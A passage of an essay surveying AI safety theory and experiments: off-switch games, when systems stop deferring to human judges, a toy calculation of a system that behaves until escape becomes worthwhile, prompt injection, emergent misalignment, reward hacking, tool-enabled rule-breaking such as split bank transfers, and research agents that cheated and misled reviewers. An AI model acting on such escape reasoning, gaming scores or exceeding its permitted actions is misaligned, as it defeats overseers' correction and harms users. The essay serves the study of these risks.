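The second step is weaker than it looks, because a widening gap between score and quality does harm only under further conditions. Suppose an agent writes several programs and keeps the one with the best test score. Each score is the program's true quality plus luck, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 programs will score about 2.2 above average and the best of 1,000 about 4.6, with half of each lead coming from quality and half from luck. Choosing from 1,000 programs instead of 10 therefore roughly doubles both the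 gap between score and quality and the gain in quality. The wider gap could do harm if, for example, the system can raise the score by means that lower the quality, such as taking effort away from things nobody measures.

The third step has some mathematical support. The theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggest that agents satisfying a few innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. This makes the earlier puzzle about the button seem less specific to one utility function. But the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* to study agents with randomly chosen desires, and found only limited cause for alarm. They would lean towards preserving those desires and keeping their options open, but he concluded that this at best weakly supports predictions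 of catastrophe.

It is also unclear how well such theorems describe real systems. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility. Training a system on a measure also selects behaviour that scored well on it, which does not guarantee that the system has a high score as its goal.

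The shared-cause argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that training produces systems that make long-term plans to increase the measure or something close to it. This premise is more plausible for a coding agent than for a chatbot. If the argument is right, we should learn more about superintelligence from experiments on agents than from experiments on chatbots.

### The off-switch game

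*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have an incentive to let people correct it, and proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain how much she would value a particular action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

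To illustrate, suppose the robot thinks that the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Its options are then worth:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Asking a perfect judge:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking the human is best because she will approve the action if it is good and block it if it is bad. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, since she would press it only to prevent a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

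Now suppose that she makes mistakes, blocking good actions and approving bad ones at the same rate, e. Asking is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e.

This falls below zero once e exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. If the judge flips a coin, asking is worth −1, halfway between the values of acting and staying off, and the robot learns nothing from her decision about whether the action is good.

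With these numbers, a robot that stops relying on its judge switches itself off, which is fairly harmless. The outcome is more worrying if the robot expects the action to be good. The table below changes only the robot's confidence in the action and keeps the payoffs the same.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking a perfect judge | Error rate above which asking stops paying | What the robot then does |
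|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | Acts without asking |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |

The same calculation applies to a coding agent considering whether to delete a folder and to a superintelligence considering whether to reorganise an economy. But a more capable system may be more confident, so it would tolerate fewer errors from the people who judge its proposals. Those proposals may also be harder to understand, so people would make more errors. Once their error rate exceeds the system's limit, the system no longer benefits from asking them. A remedy that works on one system can therefore fail on another with exactly the same incentives.

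Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. A superintelligence might similarly see adults as poor judges of its actions.

Designers cannot solve this just by keeping the robot unsure. In the same paper, extra uncertainty gives the robot a stronger reason to ask but makes it less useful, and its usefulness falls further when it has more actions to choose from.

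Even a perfect judge may not be enough if she lacks information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant with some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

| User's system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
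|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on the old system and approving on the new one, for an average of 1 point. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The user then knows that any question is about new code, so she can block the crash that scores −5 without losing the 3 points from old code.

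Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows everything the human knows, which is close to the usual picture of a superintelligence, never needs to ask. In another of their examples, a better-informed user makes the assistant ask less often, so telling people more may not restore deference.

These models have an important limitation as warnings about AI. The robot and the human share the same payoffs, so when the robot skips a question, it does so because skipping is better for her on average. Skipping becomes dangerous when the robot is confidently wrong about what she wants, which is again the problem of the imperfect measure. People want an off switch largely to protect against this kind of error, and a robot that is unaware of its error will undervalue the switch.

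Neth argues that the original result also needs other strong assumptions, including that the robot will update its beliefs correctly and has undistorted access to human preferences. In one of his examples, an assistant is 90% sure that its user would like an expensive hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant could mishear both "yes" and "no", an error rate of just over 1% would cancel the benefit of asking. Building a more cautious agent does not necessarily help. Neth explains that agents that give special weight to the worst case sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them.

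### Why a method might have to work the first time

The best-known argument for a break comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage Steven Adler quotes in his review, they argue that an AI too weak to kill everyone is also too weak to resist changes to its goals, so engineers can test their ideas on it and correct what goes wrong. Once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, the engineers' methods would have to work "on the first try", because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed.

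This argument is compatible with a shared cause, because the weak system and the strong one could acquire the same flaw in the same way. Engineers would find the flaw in the weak system and learn from it, but in the strong system it might kill them before they could apply what they learned.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine, according to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks several people's views on AI risk into premises. He thinks a guarantee of safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. People can recover from a mistake in cybersecurity, but he says existential risks allow no second chance.

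If each year carries a 1% risk of an irreversible failure, the chance of getting through a century without one is about 37%. Reducing the yearly risk to 0.01% would raise that chance to 99%. So Yampolskiy has good reason to demand very low risks, but the lack of a perfect guarantee doesn't make control hopeless, any more than it makes aircraft safety hopeless.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument might seem to require a sudden jump in ability, but a gradual increase can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Imagine a system with a bad goal that would gain 100 points by escaping, lose 50 if people caught it trying, and gain nothing by behaving. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth

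100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50,

which is positive once p exceeds one third. As its chance of success creeps up from 10% to 30%, the system passes every test. At 40%, it tries to escape. Its good record would have told the testers nothing about its goal.

This example assumes that the system has a stable goal and knows its chances. A more confused system might try to take over too early and give people a warning. A commenter on the forum post *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* accepts that a system might also do this if it expected a more powerful AI to replace it soon. But the commenter thinks that a system able to take over with about 95% confidence would still be in a significantly new situation, even after such a warning.

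The case for a break thus depends on a system at some point being able to defeat correction, and on tests of earlier systems being a poor guide to what it does then. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven. It considers several questions open, including how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. For example, developers might use that time to improve their methods or strengthen society's defences.

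If there is a break, work on today's systems could even do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, but only lets her fall from higher up. If an AI system is certain to have a serious failure, and failures get worse as it becomes more powerful, then a safety measure that postpones the first failure makes that failure worse. They consider several replies, including that safety might improve faster than the danger grows and that people might learn from the first failure, and find problems with all of them.

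That argument depends mainly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose a failure now would cause 10 units of harm and a postponed one would cause 20. A safety measure that only postpones failure increases the harm, but one with a better than even chance of preventing failure reduces the expected harm. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) raise a more modest worry that doesn't assume certain failure. They warn that techniques that work on present systems but not on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security.

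### The case for continuity

By contrast, Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not make large jumps when developers gradually increase inputs such as computing power and research effort. If this holds, researchers can test their methods on each generation of systems and correct mistaken assumptions as they appear, so they do not need methods that would work on an arbitrarily powerful AI. The plan can tolerate some surprises, as long as they are not too large, frequent or general.

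Their evidence is that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people work hard to improve, and that scores on broad sets of AI tests have risen fairly smoothly. Narrow skills are less predictable. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance performance on a task to more than 90%, and the two they describe followed increases in training computation of roughly tenfold or more. This evidence reasonably supports continuity in general ability, at least over the range observed so far.

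It is weaker evidence that danger grows smoothly. The system in the escape example became more capable in small steps, but one of those steps took it past the point where trying to escape was worthwhile. Its developers could not have located that point from a smooth trend in test scores.

Smooth progress might also be fast. Shah and colleagues deliberately make no claim about the rate of progress over calendar time, because AI systems could speed it up by doing much of the research themselves. In that case, they expect AI to do the vast majority of the thinking for safety research as well. In terms of the off-switch game, AI assistants would have to keep the human judge's error rate low as the proposals became harder to judge, but people would then depend on the assistants being right.

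Shah and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares less than it first appears. Their plan covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence to future research. They rely on continuity to justify improving methods step by step, and do not claim that today's methods would control a superintelligence.

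The remaining disagreement is mostly about which mistakes people could undo, because continuity helps only with generations of AI that people can still correct. Suppose ten generations separate current AI from superintelligence, and each has an independent 5% chance of defeating the existing safety methods in some new way. The chance of at least one such failure is about 40%. If people can shut down the system and repair the methods, a failure causes some delay and expense. If every such failure is irreversible, the chance of catastrophe is about 40%.

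Developers have some influence over which generations those are. Shah and colleagues propose a second line of defence that treats the AI as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. The system would then need to be more capable before it could defeat correction, which would give researchers more time to experiment. It is unclear how much more time they would have, and the amount matters a great deal to the argument.

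### Failures that start with attackers or groups

Agent safety also includes failures that do not depend on the three-step derivation. The email assistant forwarded invoices because of an attacker's prompt injection, not because it was optimising a bad measure or planning to avoid correction.

Shah and colleagues sort risks by the kind of response they need, and their definitions show how awkward this case is:

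- **Misuse** means that the user intends harm, but the owner of the email account is the victim.
- **Misalignment** means that the AI knowingly goes against its developer's intent, but the assistant thinks that it is following orders.
- **Mistakes** are harms that the AI does not realise it is causing, which is closer. But Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering for mistakes on the grounds that there is no adversary, and here there is one.
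- **Structural risks** come from interactions among several people, organisations or systems in which no single agent is at fault. Here a single attacker is responsible.

This suggests that the usual division between bad users and bad AIs was not made with prompt injection in mind. It does not contradict their scheme, since they say that these areas overlap and leave some things out.

One could argue that the off-switch game does cover prompt injection. In the earlier example, the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being good. If an attacker forges a fraction q of the human's answers, and the forged answers approve every bad action and block every good one, then asking is worth 6 − 14q. This is the same formula as for a human who makes mistakes at rate q.

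However, problems with the same mathematics can need different remedies. Making the robot less sure of what people want would lead it to ask for answers more often, giving the attacker another chance to forge one each time. A way to prove who sent each answer would be better. The formula also treats forged answers as evenly spread over all the decisions, while a real attacker would save them for the decisions that mattered most to him.

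Groups of agents can fail in other ways. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with compatible goals fail to act together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals harm each other or third parties.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate in a way that people don't want.

Imagine that a thousand companies tell their purchasing agents to buy extra fuel whenever the price rises by 5%. One large order pushes the price up, the agents all buy, and their orders push it up again. Every agent has followed its instructions exactly, so inspecting one would reveal no fault, and replacing it would change almost nothing. Shah and colleagues similarly define structural risks as harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls.

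A defender of the shared cause might say that the companies gave their agents an incomplete measure, since the instructions ignored the effect on everyone else. This is partly right, but fixing one agent's measure would not fix the market. It would also not be enough for every agent to understand its own company perfectly, because the companies all want the same fuel. Collusion is perhaps easier to reduce to the three steps, for example if two agents hide each other's mistakes from a monitor to protect their scores. Miscoordination is harder to reduce to them. If two cars meet on a narrow road and one always pulls to its left while the other always pulls to its right, they will crash, though each would be safe among cars that followed the same rule as it does.

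The multi-agent argument depends on the premise that a group of individually safe agents can be unsafe. The fuel and driving examples make this hard to deny. It is less clear how much of the total danger comes from groups, or whether their failures would be catastrophic.

Group failures may matter for AGI risk too. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. One agent might find data, another write software and a third plan the work, so that together they could do jobs that none could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues call this "patchwork AGI" and propose managing it by running agents in controlled markets with audits, reputations and human oversight.

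If they are right, work on groups of agents is also work on AGI risk, but that doesn't show that the two fields share the cause described in the three-step derivation. The network might be dangerous because of how its members interact, even if each had a good measure and accepted correction. A shutdown button would also be less useful, because if someone switched off one agent, others might take over its work.

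A patchwork AGI could also make the continuity assumption less reliable, because people might find a much better way to connect existing agents, and the network's ability could then rise sharply without new training. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. If outsiders discovered a technique that greatly improved models already in use, many people could suddenly gain abilities that had not been tested for safety.

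Tomašev and colleagues' argument depends on connected agents cooperating well enough to become generally capable. But if agents lose information or repeat each other's errors at every handover, the network could be less reliable than its best agent.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the superintelligence framing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because people have to turn new methods into products and organisations have to change how they work to use them.

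Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. A system's power to affect the world depends on its access to money, equipment and authority, and people can decide how much of these to grant. The two therefore see control as continuing work with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes, rather than a single contest with a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this to answer the argument about imperfect measures. Before anyone trusts a system with an important job, it will have to do well in less important ones. A system that takes its instructions too literally will fail there, and its owners will fix it or stop using it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the possibility of a system deceiving its testers as an engineering problem, though an important one.

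They also doubt that improving a model's behaviour can prevent misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the information needed to distinguish advertising from fraud, because the difference depends on how the sender uses the email. So they would put many of the defences elsewhere, such as in the recipient's email filter.

On this view, all four fields can share many remedies, because none of them has to deal with a machine that people cannot restrain. Superintelligence control then becomes an extension of ordinary safety and security work.

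The view depends on two premises. The first is that people will give AI systems power slowly and only after good results. This seems more likely for hospitals and power stations than for software, where a company can give a coding agent access to its servers in an afternoon and may feel pressure to do so before its competitors. The second is that systems will behave much the same with more power as they did with less. This is a sensible assumption about a system that fails through clumsiness, since its mistakes will show up early, but a poor one about a system like the one in the escape example, which behaves well because it doesn't yet expect to get away with behaving badly.

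## Experiments on whether failures and remedies carry over between settings

Theory doesn't settle how far a result about one system applies to another, but researchers can test part of this directly. Experiments so far have tested whether results carry over from a narrow task to general behaviour, from conversation to action, and from weaker models to stronger ones.

### From one bad habit to general misbehaviour

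Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow task to others, is the best-known experimental evidence for a shared cause. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the insecure code from the original experiments and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training a model on the rest could still make it misaligned, although the sequences contained no code or advice. The insecure code had evidently changed something more general than GPT-4.1's programming habits.

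Narrow training in different subjects also seems to have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three models with narrow training in medicine, finance or sports. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its subject, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

The researchers then measured whether the training had made particular misaligned answers more likely relative to acceptable ones. They used 50 pairs of answers that the medical model had written. The misaligned answer had become relatively more likely in all 50 pairs for the finance model and in 49 for the sports model. This suggests that the three models learned the same disposition from different training data. However, the researchers had selected the pairs, and models can favour the same answer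 for different internal reasons. Most answers to the 168 questions were also not misaligned, so whatever the models had learned did not determine everything they did.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the effect as broad but uneven. They could predict how well a model would do on individual questions after the narrow training from its internal activity on those questions beforehand. The changes in that activity on the training prompts had a moderate to high overlap with the changes on unrelated test prompts. So part of the change was shared, but where the misbehaviour appeared depended partly on the model before training.

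Reward hacking can arise by accident in ordinary training, whereas few companies would deliberately train a product to write insecure code. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) summarises a November 2025 report by researchers at Anthropic, in which reward hacking in production training environments caused general misalignment, both in safety tests and in realistic agent tasks. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens also point out that the Anthropic work used closed models and reported few training details, which made it hard for others to reproduce the result or check whether it applied to other models.

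An independent replication now exists. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers built a simple open-source training environment that a model could cheat in, and found that learning to cheat there increased misalignment on other tests. They also tried several remedies:

- **Removing the opportunity.** Training in an environment without the loophole reduced misalignment.
- **Inoculation prompting.** The instructions during training tell the model to misbehave, so cheating becomes a form of obedience. This reduced misalignment too.
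- **Implanting a belief.** The researchers trained the model on invented documents meant to protect it in a similar way. Tests of its behaviour suggested that it had taken on the intended belief, but misalignment spread anyway.

Inoculation prompting succeeds even though the model still learns to cheat, so what spreads may depend on the context in which the model learned the behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Such remedies may not remove the problem, however. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model would then pass a test that lacked the trigger and misbehave later when the trigger appeared.

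### One disposition or several?

If these failures all came from a single disposition, such as a general willingness to harm people for a reward, then a feature that protected models in one setting should protect them in others. Eshuijs and colleagues tested a similar prediction. They trained 11 models with reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. The models had 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

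Another AI model played the users and scored each response by how much it would please them. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning that they liked advice that would hurt them later. In one example, a user who hoped to work in fashion asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot encouraged it. The models could also please these users in harmless ways, such as asking them questions.

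Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users. They then calculated the rank correlation with model size, which runs from −1 (larger models always did better) to 1 (larger models always did worse):

| Setting | Harmful way to please the user | Correlation between size and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encouraging an existing problem, such as drug use | −0.84 |
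| General advice chatbot | Encouraging a first try at something harmful | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's politics | +0.72 |

The reversal is surprising because the first two settings are very similar. To find its cause, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. Once they described the chatbot as a therapist, larger models were no longer consistently worse. The results came close to those of the therapy setting only after the researchers also stated explicitly that some users were vulnerable and removed the clues in the users' writing style. Larger models apparently paid more attention to explicit reasons for caution, which helped them protect people in one setting. They were also better at noticing that a user wanted approval, and in another setting they used this ability to exploit people.

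The study's full title says that the effect of safety training depends on the environment, but the evidence for this is partly indirect. The direct test used two 7-billion-parameter models from before their safety training, in the therapy setting. They became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful behaviour, so safety training clearly helped in that setting. In the other settings, the main evidence is that larger models did worse, which does not show that safety training was the cause.

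Early tests did little to predict these results. Before training, three Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no measurable difference in how they treated the two kinds of user. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model was more exploitative than the two smaller models in its family. The users were simulated and the models were small, so the exact correlations may not hold for real products.

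I would expect a single bad disposition to produce more uniform results than these. They fit better with a partly shared cause, where narrow training can make a model more likely to misbehave in general, but the details of each setting affect whether and how it does. If so, cheating by a coding assistant is evidence that it may also fail in other ways, but it is hard to predict which ones from the cheating alone.

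### The same request in chat and with tools

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to commit fraud should also refuse to commit it. Several groups have tested whether models behave this way by giving matching harmful requests to the same model in conversation and as an agent with tools.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, ran the clearest comparison. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public set of tests for agents, and changed the instructions and tools around each request but not its wording. All eight models refused less often as agents, with refusal rates falling by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

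| Model | Refused in chat | Refused as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 67.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 78.0% |

Larger models did not consistently retain more of their caution. The larger Llama model lost much less than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen and Gemma models lost more than the smaller ones. Refusal rates in chat also poorly predicted refusal rates with tools, because most models refused nearly everything in chat.

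Some of the gap could come from the scoring, because another AI model judged the chat replies, while a program checked whether agents had called the tools needed for the harmful task. But Rodríguez and colleagues also tested a condition in which the model could see the tools but was told to reply in words, and they scored it the same way as the agent condition. The small Llama model refused 39.5% of requests in that condition and 9.6% as an agent, so a large difference remains even when the scoring is the same.

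*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly sharp drop in refusals with the same small Llama model and different requests. The model refused 58% of them in chat and 3% as an agent. Because the chat refusal rate varied from 94% to 58% depending on the requests, the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

Pan and colleagues traced much of the change to the format in which software describes tools to a model. They measured how often an internal signal associated with refusal was stronger for a random harmful request than for a random harmless one. This happened 92.7% of the time in chat, 74.0% with tool descriptions in the usual structured format, and 88.5% with the same descriptions in plain text. Keeping the structure but replacing the words with nonsense gave only 77.6%, so the format mattered more than what the tools did. One explanation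 they offer is that training on tool use has taught models to treat this format as a cue to act.

Rodríguez and colleagues also examined their models' internals and found that information about harmfulness was still present when the models had tools. But it had to be considerably stronger before a model refused, and the models relied on partly different groups of neurons with and without tools. Neither explanation requires the model to have a bad goal or a plan to avoid correction. The models in these experiments seem to have learned to be cautious mainly in conversation.

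*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) counted only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. With tools available, five open models responded to between 10% and 52% of the matching requests with an unsafe tool call. The chat and agent versions matched less closely than in the other two studies, because the researchers adapted the wording to each setting and named particular tools in the agent versions. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but this is not evidence of good judgement, because it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those uses was unsafe.

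The failure also occurs with requests that are not harmful in themselves. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two models to make bank transfers under a limit of $1,000, with a rule against splitting larger payments. In one example, a model without tools responded that it could not transfer $2,000, but when given tools it made two transfers of $1,000.

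Llama 3.1 70B never recommended breaking the rules in text, but with tools it broke them or tried to in 63% of ordinary cases and 85% of ambiguous ones. With tools, Mistral 7B did so in none of the ordinary cases and 76% of the ambiguous ones. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but in the results Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. The comparison between text and tool use is also uneven because a model without tools can only recommend a forbidden transfer, not make one.

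Most of this evidence comes from open models well behind the frontier. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but they compared words with actions in the same run, not a chatbot with an agent. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's text refusals came with a forbidden tool call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's. They scored refusals on the final message, after the tool calls, so a model could have looked up private records and then declined to reveal them. That would still be a failure, since the model should not have opened the records.

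These studies also tested remedies. Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to the instructions and measured how often models made unsafe tool calls on requests they had refused in chat. The rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. They also tried to restore the refusal signal to its level in chat. This prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped using tools altogether.

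Pan and colleagues had more success with a safeguard that checks each request in a separate step before the agent acts on it. The safeguard gives the model a plain-text description of the tools and asks whether the request is safe. The request goes to the normal agent only if the model answers yes. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% and reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 25.6% to 2.5%. The same safeguard therefore helped against two different threats, malicious users and strangers who plant instructions in documents.

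### From weaker models to stronger ones

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed using existing models to study how people might supervise a superintelligence. They had a weak model label examples, trained a stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones, and measured how much better the stronger model performed than the weak one. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

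Suppose a weak model gets 60% of questions right, and a strong model would get 90% right if trained on correct labels. If the strong model gets 80% right after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered two thirds of the gap. In the original experiments, GPT-4 often came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks after learning from a model about as capable as GPT-2. This was encouraging because GPT-4 did not simply copy the weaker model's mistakes, but it still performed below its own ability. Calculating how much of the gap was recovered also requires correct answers, which people would not have for a problem that only a superintelligence could solve.

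A more recent experiment is closer to how companies might work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and brought Opus's score on an automated safety audit to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

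This is good evidence that a model can help train a slightly stronger one. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, Sonnet scored 156 and the early Opus 158. That Opus version had already received some alignment training, and the researchers measured success with the same kind of audit whose score Sonnet was trying to improve. Because Sonnet could use an outside score to see which solutions worked, the experiment does not show that a weaker supervisor can recognise good behaviour without one.

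Supervisors also need to know what sort of mistakes to expect. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked whether the errors of capable models look more like consistently pursuing a wrong goal or like incoherence. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and split the errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. An agent's error is bias if it deletes the same important file every time, and mostly variance if it fails in a different way each time.

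They found that errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied, but in several experiments larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They concluded that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. If so, the theoretical argument about systems that plan to avoid correction would apply to a smaller share of the danger.

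However, failures can follow a consistent pattern even when variance makes up a high share of the error. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. Suppose a model cheats in the same way on 45% of attempts and behaves well on the rest. If cheating counts as an error of 1 and honesty as 0, the average squared error is 0.45. The squared bias is 0.45², or about 0.20, which leaves about 0.25 as variance. More than half of the error would therefore count as incoherence, even though the model used the same purposeful trick every time it cheated.

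None of these experiments includes a superintelligent system, so they cannot show that a remedy would work on a system able to defeat correction. They also cannot rule out a sharp break in later models, even though none appears among current ones. They can still show that a remedy fails under easier conditions. If refusals learned in chat do not reliably carry over to a 70-billion-parameter model with tools, developers have no good reason to assume that they would carry over to a superintelligence. Even this inference is imperfect, because a remedy might work better on more capable models, as safety training seemed to in the therapy setting.

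### Using AI systems to do alignment research

If people cannot find remedies for stronger systems quickly enough, AI systems might do much of the research. Chen and colleagues' main experiments tested whether AI systems could do this for ten known failures, including flattery, deception, prompt injection, power seeking and reward hacking. People study these failures under different names, so the experiments also test whether one research method suits them all.

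For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and submitted the model for scoring. It then used the score to choose its next attempt. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. An evaluator rejected any method that made the trained model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

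The agents reduced all ten failures. The best-scoring methods also improved results on a test the agents had not optimised, and the selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also improved behaviour for almost every failure in longer simulated conversations. This generalisation depended on giving the agents several different tests to optimise, because agents that optimised only one did not find a method that generalised.

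Twenty-eight experienced researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, but they see it as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests, agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

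The results give mixed support to the idea of a shared remedy. The same research procedure worked on every failure, but it usually led to different methods. To reduce flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained a model on its own non-flattering answers. To reduce power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer the better of two responses. This difference may partly reflect the agents' tendency to follow whatever dominated the existing literature. Because fixing one failure can worsen another, agents in further experiments on two larger models looked for methods that would reduce all ten failures together, and they found some.

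The agents had the same weakness they were meant to correct. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. Chen and colleagues excluded the attempts they caught, and none became a reported method. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined one could manipulate the evaluation.

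Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that success on such tasks need not extend to the problems that matter most for superintelligence. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where people can check whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. They worry about the ones that people systematically misjudge.

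Deciding whether a new system is safe to release involves several such judgements. Developers cannot put a dangerous system in a position to cause a catastrophe to see what it does, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how far that evidence applies to the new system. If agents learn to produce research that human reviewers approve of, their remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. This could happen even if no agent deliberately sabotages the research.

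People can also make errors when they combine results that are individually correct. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a new system is secretly pursuing its own aims. They run ten tests, each of which a safe system always passes and a deceptive one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, passing all ten reduces the chance that the system is deceptive to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets any deceptive system pass, the same results reduce it only to about 17%. Agents trained on the same data could produce a lot of research with shared flaws like this, and people might trust the conclusions more because so much research supports them.

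Chen and colleagues largely accept this limit. They chose failures that have public tests, say that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. So the two papers disagree less about what agents have achieved than their titles suggest. It is still an open question how much of the work needed for superintelligence can be turned into tasks with reliable scores.

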